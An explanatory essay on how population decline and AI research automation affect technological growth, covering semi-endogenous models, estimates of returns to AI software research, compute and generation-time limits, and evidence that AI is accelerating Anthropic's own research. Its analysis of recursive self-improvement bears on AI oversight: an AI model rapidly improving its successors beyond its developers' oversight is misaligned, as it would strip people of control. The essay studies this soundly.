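Fewer than 10 million people, one or two in every thousand, do research full time, so even a smaller population could have many more researchers than today. Jones observes that the United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and that China and India each have at least as many. As poorer countries develop, he can imagine the number of researchers tripling or even increasing sevenfold. With λσ/β at one third, that would eventually make technology 1.44 or 1.91 times as advanced as it would otherwise be.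 If half the effect came within a century, it would add 0.2–0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

Many potential inventors in rich countries never become inventors either. Jones cites Brouillette's finding that women were less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and still less than 12% in 2016. Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers behind this gap could raise American growth by up to 0.3 percentage points a year over the next century. Bell and colleagues found that children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors. Girls, children of some races and children in poor neighborhoods have less contact with inventors than other children with the same math scores.

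These reserves could postpone the decline for a long time. A sevenfold rise in the share of people doing research would hold the number of researchers constant for 195 years while population fell by 1% a year, or for nearly five centuries at 0.4%. Many of the newcomers would be talented people who never had the chance to do research, so they need not be less able than existing researchers, even though Ekerdt and Wu found that newcomers were less able when American research expanded in the past.

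Still, this is a level effect with a limit. If all 7 billion people in Jones's calculation did research, technology would be only about nine times as advanced. Some of the reserve of potential researchers is also shrinking. China's population will fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100 in the United Nations projection, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow* (2024). EcoWatch reports that India's will peak at 1.7 billion in the 2060s and then decline by 12%. China will therefore find it harder to replace potential researchers who miss out on good schooling today, unless AI programs do the research instead.

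### Could fewer people be better off?

Fewer people would each have more land, water and minerals, the gain that mattered most in a Malthusian economy. In *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, Kuruc (2026) measures the size of this gain today by the share of income that goes to the owners of natural resources. They received between 2.5% and 7.5% of the world's income over the past 50 years, and they receive less than 1% of income in the United States today. Their share would be much larger if farmland were so scarce that people risked starvation, because people would then pay almost anything for food. Kuruc concludes that a 1% smaller world population would raise income per person by about 0.05% through this channel.

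If λσ/β is one third, a population 1% smaller also means technology about 0.33% less advanced in the long run. This loss is more than six times the gain in resources. However, the gain comes sooner, and Kuruc's measure covers only resources that somebody owns and charges for.

The climate is the obvious example of a resource that no one owns, but population changes too slowly to affect it much. Kuruc and his coauthors simulated an immediate return to replacement fertility in every country now below it. World population would be 17% larger in 2100 than in the baseline projection, and the additional warming by 2200 would be less than 0.1°C. In the worst emissions scenarios, the additional warming would be up to a third of a degree, on top of six degrees. Kuruc adds that a sea wall costs the same regardless of population, so each taxpayer pays less when there are more of them.

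Data on birth rates and productivity pose a more serious challenge. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) summarizes a study by Acemoglu, Autor, Beirne and Scott, which found that countries with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26% higher output per worker in 2020. Lower birth rates also went with faster productivity growth and more patents for labor-saving technology, and wages grew faster in American areas with fewer births. The researchers suggest that a shortage of workers encourages companies to invent ways to do without them.

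This may well be right, and the semi-endogenous model leaves it out. But the study compares places that share ideas with the rest of the world, so it cannot show what would happen if births fell everywhere. If scarcity makes each remaining researcher more inventive, that could offset some of the loss. To offset all of it permanently, researchers would have to become more productive as fast as their numbers fell.

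Over a few decades, low fertility probably has a modest effect on a single country's living standards. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, finds that the effect in the United States is likely to be negative but small, and slow to arrive. A return to replacement fertility would lower American living standards for several decades, because children need care and schooling long before they produce anything.

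In Jones's result, living standards also stop rising rather than fall. In a discussion also titled *The End of Economic Growth?*, the Yale economist Sam Kortum (2022) imagined the last million people on Earth and wrote that he was not sure he cared "if they're only 2.7 times richer than us".

### Whether birth rates will recover

The limit on technology applies only if population keeps shrinking, so a lasting recovery in fertility would remove it, but there is little sign of one. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) look at the number of children women have over their whole lives, because annual figures fall when women postpone having children. Where this number has become low, it has not rebounded. Government incentives can greatly increase annual births without changing the lifetime total much.

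Recovery could also come from groups that never stopped having large families. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose fertility rate has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. If such groups kept their high birth rates and most of their children stayed in the group, they would eventually outnumber everyone else. That would take generations, and the history of birth rates gives some reason to doubt that all the children would live as their parents did.

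Jones finds that waiting to reverse a population decline could do harm. In a version of his model where people choose how many children to have, they weigh their wish for descendants against the working time they give up. They ignore the ideas their children might contribute to everybody else, so they have too few children. A planner who counted those ideas might choose a growing population. But after a long decline, the population is small relative to the stock of knowledge, so one more person would increase that stock by only a tiny percentage. Past some point, even the planner would let the population keep shrinking.

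Whether the trap exists depends on the model's parameters and on how one values people who might never be born, but timing matters regardless of both. *Long-term population projections* (2024) finds that any stable size the world population reaches depends on when fertility starts to return toward replacement. If the population is declining by 0.4% a year, each century of delay makes that stable size a third smaller.

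## AI laboratories in which programs do the research

If programs can do research, the research force need not shrink when the population does. The simplest way to include AI in the idea production function is to treat programs as extra researchers who arrive from outside, like the expellees in West Germany. But programs that work on AI also make other programs more efficient, so research enlarges the research force. That would restart the feedback loop between technology and population, which ended when richer parents chose to have fewer children.

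### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask how much research it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which Bloom and colleagues give as an alternative to λ = 1 and β = 3.1. The ratio λ/β is 0.31, almost the same as with the other pair. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year since the 1930s, so technology should grow at 0.31 × 4%, or about 1.25% a year. Over a century, that would make technology about 3.5 times as advanced.

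To get there in ten years, technology has to grow ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year. With λ = 0.75, this takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times as much research from the start. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast, so research effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over a decade, that multiplies research effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620 times. If research effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it has to roughly double every year.

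No human workforce could grow that fast. The AI workforce might, because companies install more chips and better software gets more work out of each one. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year, while the computing capacity for running models grew 2.5-fold. Together these would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year. Their conservative scenario begins when AI programs do as much research as people, and assumes that efficiency then improves 2.5-fold a year and computing capacity doubles. AI research effort would then grow fivefold a year and be about ten million times as large after a decade.

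They calculate that technology would end the decade about 50 times as advanced, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate. Solving the equation in continuous time gives a factor of 33 instead, or about 280 years, which is still far more than a century. Diminishing returns are severe, since ten million times as much research produces only 33 times as much technology, but research grows enough to outweigh them.

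The calculation assumes that research requires only thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug trials take time however many people analyze them, and that laboratories need equipment and manual labor. They therefore try a more pessimistic equation, in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to growth. Even if ideas never get harder to find, as this version assumes, ten million times as much research raises growth only from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" once ideas do get harder to find. That case is doubtful even if ideas don't get harder to find, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade and averages about 10.6%, which adds up to 70 years of progress.

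MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for fields that have to wait for experiments. That may be true if one counts discoveries, but A measures productivity, and new mathematics raises productivity only where somebody can use it. Their stronger reply is that, with so much thinking available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing and analyzing each experiment, and could learn much more from old data.

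The right λ for programs is also unknown. Ekerdt and Wu found that American researchers became less able on average as their number grew. This doesn't happen with copies of a program, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think λ may be closer to 1 for AI. But identical copies might be more likely than people to have the same ideas, which would lower λ.

### When research enlarges the research force

In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows at a rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse simply assume. To explain the growth, let A now stand for one part of technology, the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research a given amount of computing can do. Let C be compute, the computing capacity available to run programs. If programs do all the research,

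R = C × A.

Twice as many chips run twice as many AI researchers, and so does software that needs half as much computing for the same work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts this into the idea production function, a step that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had taken in a similar form in 1985:

growth of A = θ (CA)^λ A^(−β) = θ C^λ A^(λ−β).

If C stays fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ. Further improvements also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates, and in the equation A becomes infinite after 1/((λ − β) × current growth rate) years. If λ equals β, software improves exponentially, and if λ is smaller, growth slows even though programs do all the research.

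In a Malthusian economy, population growth accelerated if λ was larger than the land share times β. The same condition applies to software, with compute in place of land and a share of one. Compute is a stricter limit than land because extra farmers grew extra food on the same land, while extra programs running on a fixed set of chips don't produce more chips. The AI population therefore rises only in proportion to A.

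| | Malthusian economy, land share one third | AI programs, fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on population | Land | Compute |
| Population after A doubles | × 8 | × 2 |
| Growth accelerates if | λ > β/3 | λ > β |
| Highest β that allows this at λ = 1 | 3 | 1 |

If improving AI software were as hard as improving the American economy, where β is about 3, the loop would slow down. But companies can also spend their income on more chips, and *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) finds that the loop may then sustain itself even with β at the American level. New factories and power plants take years to build, so most of the debate about AI laboratories concerns what better software could achieve without them.

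The equation describes a growing number of equally able researchers, which Ord calls a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a lower bound, because programs could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more effective.

### How fast software gets harder to improve

If research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. This is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, and the loop accelerates if it is above one. The β of chips was hard to compare with that of the whole economy because β depends on the unit of measurement. In principle, this problem doesn't arise here, because A has to measure the amount of research that a chip can do.

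One of the older estimates, by Erdil and colleagues, is for a chess program, which is useful because frequent data on software research are rare, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains. Each doubling of the effort put into the program produced only 0.83 doublings of its efficiency, so β is about 1.2 if λ = 1. Later estimates concern AI itself. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of published papers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that software alone could plausibly drive accelerating progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates this acceleration with compute held constant. The newest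 estimate is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which also collects the earlier ones.

| Estimate | Software | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, λ/β | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.2 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | 1–4 | 0.25–1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 0.8 |
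| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 0.8 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 0.5 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 0.9 |

All these values of β are far below 3, so software seems much easier to keep improving than the economy as a whole. But they are close to the threshold of 1, and most of the ranges include values both above and below it.

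Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is the growth of AI software efficiency divided by the growth of staff at the leading laboratories, both measured in doublings. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, while staff grew about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings.

The equation above assumes that programs can do all research tasks. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks still require people, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. With Tadepalli's value for how well tasks substitute, an unlimited supply of AI labor could raise research effort at most sixfold if programs could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if they could do 90%. Progress therefore accelerates only if programs both take over new tasks and become more efficient fast enough. Without efficiency gains, the same chips have to cover more work as programs take over tasks. Tadepalli compares these gains to population growth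 for AI labor.

Tadepalli estimates how fast programs take over tasks using a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets programs do about 60% of the work that was left for people. At this pace, programs are probably taking over tasks fast enough, even counting only the part of the pace that comes from better software, and efficiency is the likelier obstacle.

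Progress accelerated in 49% of 200,000 random combinations of plausible input values. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure AI by its score on a capabilities index instead of counting copies. They multiply three effects: how much research improves software, how much better software raises the score, and how much a higher score adds to research. They estimate that progress would accelerate by itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from companies' own reports puts the actual effect at about 9%, though it has been rising.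 In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's coauthors call these estimates "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Weak data and a stretched model

Researchers can't measure the inputs to AI research well. Ho and Whitfill's count of papers on language models misses useful work in other fields. For example, work on computer vision largely inspired residual connections, a technique that modern language models rely on. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out universities. University research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimated λ/β.

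The growth of efficiency is even less certain. Tadepalli pools four estimates, the highest of which is about thirteen times the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimate is the lowest, retrained old kinds of models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the model, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If most innovations improve efficiency only because companies keep training larger models, past progress is a poor basis for predicting what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

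Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equation holds so far outside the range of its data. Economists built it for a world in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, not a thousandfold in a few years. It puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough AI researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. It also treats quality as interchangeable with quantity, whereas unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would contribute almost nothing. Tadepalli makes the same point about people, noting that in the standard model enough first-year students can always replace one brilliant researcher.

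Even if progress began to accelerate, the acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI improves only some of the methods that determine efficiency. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and programs are good at improving only one of them. Even if they reduced the computing for that process to nothing, the total would fall only by half. The feedback loop might look very strong while the programs were improving that process, then stop when there was nothing left in it to improve.

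### Chips for experiments

The equation includes compute only for running the AI researchers, but they also need chips to test their ideas, usually by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the chips for experiments stayed the same, most of the new researchers might have no chips to test their ideas on.

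A formula shows how strict this limit could be. Let K be the chips available for experiments and L the amount of thinking that people and programs do, both equal to 1 today:

R = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ is, the less one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows, so research effort cannot rise above 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level. With ρ = −0.2, the cap is 2^5, or 32. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure, about 30, for the speed-up from unlimited superintelligent researchers at this value of ρ. Such a speed-up would be enormous but not self-sustaining.

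Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace chips. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of chips to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to chips. A high value means the company can easily substitute one for the other. The condition for acceleration depends on this elasticity.

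| Elasticity of substitution | Software progress accelerates with fixed compute if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × (1 − compute's share of research) > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

In the last case, acceleration is practically impossible, because it would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, human researchers could have set off the explosion by themselves.

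Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing in AI research, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing, which implies that thinking could easily replace chips. It fell to −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

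The answers differ because chips became much cheaper relative to staff, while large experiments became more expensive. A company that buys more chips as they get cheaper seems to be replacing people with chips. If it keeps paying for large experiments as their price rises, it seems unable to do without them. Counting chips fits discoveries that work equally well in small and large models, while counting large experiments fits those that can be confirmed only at full size.

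The data cannot show which is right. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies nine times as much for research as for training. The two sources may define training differently, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about how laboratories use their chips.

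Eth and Davidson respond to the objection by arguing that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed number of chips can run more and more of them. This helps if researchers keep testing their ideas on models of the same ability, but not if they need models close to the best available, because companies use the freed computing power to train better models and the experiments grow along with them. AI researchers could get around this limit by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. A method that works at a thousandth of the size allows a thousand times as many experiments. But while that ratio stays constant, it raises the level of progress without removing the limit, so the predictions would have to keep getting better.

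Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case, with an elasticity of exactly one. They estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of laboratories' research spending. Only a third of λ then counts, so efficiency would have to double three times for each doubling of research effort. None of the central estimates is that high. Tadepalli's newer figures leave out computing for experiments, so the 49% is probably too high if experiments are a serious limit. To test whether they are, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing and comparing how many useful ideas they produce.

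### The time each round takes

The equation also assumes that a discovery speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory must first test the improvement, build it into a new model and put that model to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and population growth.

If rounds can never be shorter than some minimum, A cannot become infinite at a finite date, because only a limited number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. This holds even though laboratories work on many improvements at once. Ord gets the same result from a continuous equation in which today's progress depends on the software that existed a fixed time earlier.

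For example, if λ = 1, β = 0.5 and compute is fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to √A. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year, continuous improvement makes it infinite after 1/(0.5 × 100%), or two years. With three-month rounds of improvement, the first round adds 25%, which brings A to 1.25. The second adds 25% × √1.25, or about 28%.

| Years | Continuous improvement | Three-month rounds | One-year rounds |
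|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 6.1 | 2 |
| 2 | Infinite | 18 | 4.8 |
| 3 | – | 1,700 | 15 |
| 4 | – | 400 billion | 76 |

Growth is faster than exponential in both right-hand columns because the percentage gain increases every round, but A stays finite at every date. With three-month rounds, software would still pass any plausible physical limit within four years. With one-year rounds, the same β and initial growth rate produce a 76-fold gain. The length of a round therefore matters as much in practice as the values of λ and β, and Ord suggests that governments could require laboratories to report how long their rounds take.

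A can become infinite only if the rounds keep getting shorter. In Solomonoff's version, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. A program can rewrite its instructions and tools in seconds, but improving only these would soon stop helping. Better methods of training take months to develop and apply, and new ways of making chips can take decades.

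It is therefore hard to predict a laboratory's progress from data. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. Ord argues that no finite set of observations can show whether the process would explode, unless one already knows the form of the equation.

Ord considers it plausible that each round will improve software by about the same percentage. Growth would then speed up while programs took over from people and the rounds got shorter. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, growth would settle at a fast but steady exponential rate. It would later slow down as software approached the limits set by its chips, training data or basic design.

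## What AI has added to research so far

By the autumn of 2026, AI programs were doing a growing part of the research at the companies that build them. In the idea production function, they increase R by the number of researchers they are equivalent to. Nobody can observe this number directly, so companies measure code output, employees estimate how much faster they work with AI, and outside evaluators compare the pace of progress before and after AI came into use.

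### Counting code

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, counts the lines of code that its engineers add to its shared codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer added 8 times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) cites a securities filing in which daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

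Lines of code measure only the quantity of output, and Anthropic itself calls the figure of 8 "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to write, engineers also take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to one type of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Counting this as four years of research would exaggerate its value, because Anthropic would probably not have paid anyone to spend four years on it.

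Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's own models rated who had led each piece of work, and people still supervised the work. If people did as much research as before and the work Claude led was equally valuable, total research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as large. But this calculation leaves out Claude's help with the other 74%, and it values work that nobody would otherwise have done as highly as the rest.

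A survey avoids part of this problem. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its newest model compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

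### Twice the pace of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the results of research instead. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

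| Measure | Comparison | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Third quarter of 2026 with 2024 | Over 45 |
| Code per typical engineer | Second quarter of 2026 with 2024 | 8 |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output | With and without AI, March 2026 | 4 |
| Growth of test scores, Anthropic's models | Before and after October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Growth of test scores, all developers' models | Before and after October 2025 | 1.4 |

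The multiples get smaller as the measure gets closer to actual progress. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If that guess is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With λ = 1, that speedup requires 1.8 times as much research effort, so AI added the equivalent of 0.8 times the existing research staff. With λ = 0.5, it requires 3.2 times as much effort, so AI added the equivalent of more than twice the staff.

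This calculation probably understates the programs' contribution, because it assumes that all progress comes from research effort. Some comes from larger training runs, which additional researchers do not speed up, so they would have to speed up the rest by more to produce the same overall gain. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that progress doubles when staff work about 5 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would require a speedup of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it was observing. If progress depends on a fixed power of working speed, a 1.8-fold gain in progress means that staff now work about 4 times as fast by Redwood's guess and 23 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate. The number of researchers AI is worth is therefore much less certain than the amount by which progress has accelerated.

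Even the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzes the scores. The tests cover tasks with clear answers, which may not represent AI research or other real work. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies developed models that reason step by step. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent acceleration is in addition to the earlier one.

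Outsiders also cannot check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it.

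The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

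### More code than software

Programmers elsewhere show a similar gap between input and output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and design, testing and review take the rest. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 0.77, of the original time. The same team can then make 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the gain would be only 56%. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and it is the same problem as Jones's weak links. Anthropic has run into it too, because its engineers now struggle to review all the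 code Claude writes.

However, faster coding does not necessarily mean worse code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that quality held up, although developers could also have met the order by splitting their work into smaller changes.

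Neither study measures λ, because in each study AI sped up only one kind of work and people still did much of the rest. If AI could design, test and review software as well as it writes code, the same increase in coding could lead to many more releases.

### Discoveries that people had missed

Mathematics provides clearer evidence that AI can add new ideas. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

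By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that another famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns when a calculation built from polynomials can be reversed using only polynomials. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone can check the counterexample very quickly, but brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

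Able people had worked on both problems for decades, so these results are more than an increase in the amount of research. Programs also do not need university posts, and a shortage of posts limited what the Soviet mathematicians could add in America. But we cannot tell from the successes alone how many attempts failed, and few fields have answers that are so easy to check.

In an experiment at Anthropic, human researchers and a team of Claude agents worked on the same problem, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and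 the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

AI models are weaker at deciding what to do next, though they are improving. Anthropic had models suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. In April 2026 the best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A Claude model judged both sets of suggestions.

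### A thousand copies of one researcher

The agents in Anthropic's experiment cost about $22.50 an hour, and adding another required no extra training. If the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents worked ten times as many hours as they did.

Programs can also work faster than people. One researcher who works ten times as fast can build each step on the last, which ten people working at once cannot do. Greater speed therefore avoids duplication, except when the researcher has to wait for an experiment to finish.

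There is some evidence that copies of one AI model, which share the same training, often produce the same ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model propose 4,000 research ideas on a topic and found that only about 200 were different. However, human experts rated a selection of the model's ideas as more novel than ideas from other experts. The model is now two years old, and newer ones may produce fewer duplicates.

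To see how this could affect λ, suppose a program can produce 200 different ideas on some question, and each attempt yields one of them at random.

| Attempts | Different ideas found | After doubling the attempts | λ that would give the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 36 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 127 | 173 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 200 | 0.01 |

The first few copies add nearly as much as separate people would, but the thousandth adds almost nothing, so no single value of λ describes both small and very large teams of copies. People with different educations would presumably have more than 200 ideas among them, so doubling their number would keep helping for longer.

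In experiments, repeated attempts have strongly diminishing returns even when a computer can recognize the right answer. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a model try to fix a set of software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. This is 3.5 times as many fixes for 250 times as many attempts, equivalent to a λ of about 0.23. Without an automatic way to recognize correct answers, the usual methods of choosing among them stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

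These figures are probably too pessimistic for a whole research program, because both studies had one model work on the same questions repeatedly. A laboratory can give each copy a different problem or different papers to read, or use several models. Copies can also immediately share what they have tried, as the agents in Anthropic's experiment did. The value of λ for AI researchers therefore depends partly on how people organize them.

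### Joining distant ideas

Many inventions combine existing ideas. Edison, for example, came up with electric lighting for homes by combining his light bulb with the idea of a distribution network, which gas suppliers already used. AI might help because it can draw on far more fields than any one person can. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how companies would use this ability.

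In their model, companies choose how far apart the ideas they try to combine should be. Distant ideas are harder to combine, but success adds more to knowledge. If d is the distance, expected growth in the baseline version is

growth of A = successes per year × ln(1 + d^0.6).

If the distance falls from 1 to 0.5, the gain from each success falls by 27%, so companies must succeed 37% more often to keep growth the same.

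AI makes it easier to combine ideas, especially distant ones, which should lead companies to try riskier combinations. But it also helps their competitors. A successful company earns monopoly profits only until somebody improves on its invention, and combining distant ideas gives others more opportunities to do so. Once AI does enough of the research, companies may therefore return to safer combinations.

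In the baseline simulation, the distance is greatest when AI does about 80% of research tasks, and growth keeps rising after that. In an alternative simulation, the distance is greatest at about 25%, while growth peaks at about 70% and then falls because more frequent successes no longer make up for smaller ones. Total successes rise with the number of research teams to the power 0.5 in the baseline and 0.7 in the alternative. This exponent is the counterpart of λ, so the alternative has less duplication. Growth eventually falls there partly because competitors arrive sooner.

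This slowdown is only a possibility, because the parameter values are illustrative. It depends on competition for profits, so it would not apply to a mathematician who uses AI to look for a proof. If distant combinations opened up no more opportunities for competitors than close ones, AI would never make companies less adventurous.

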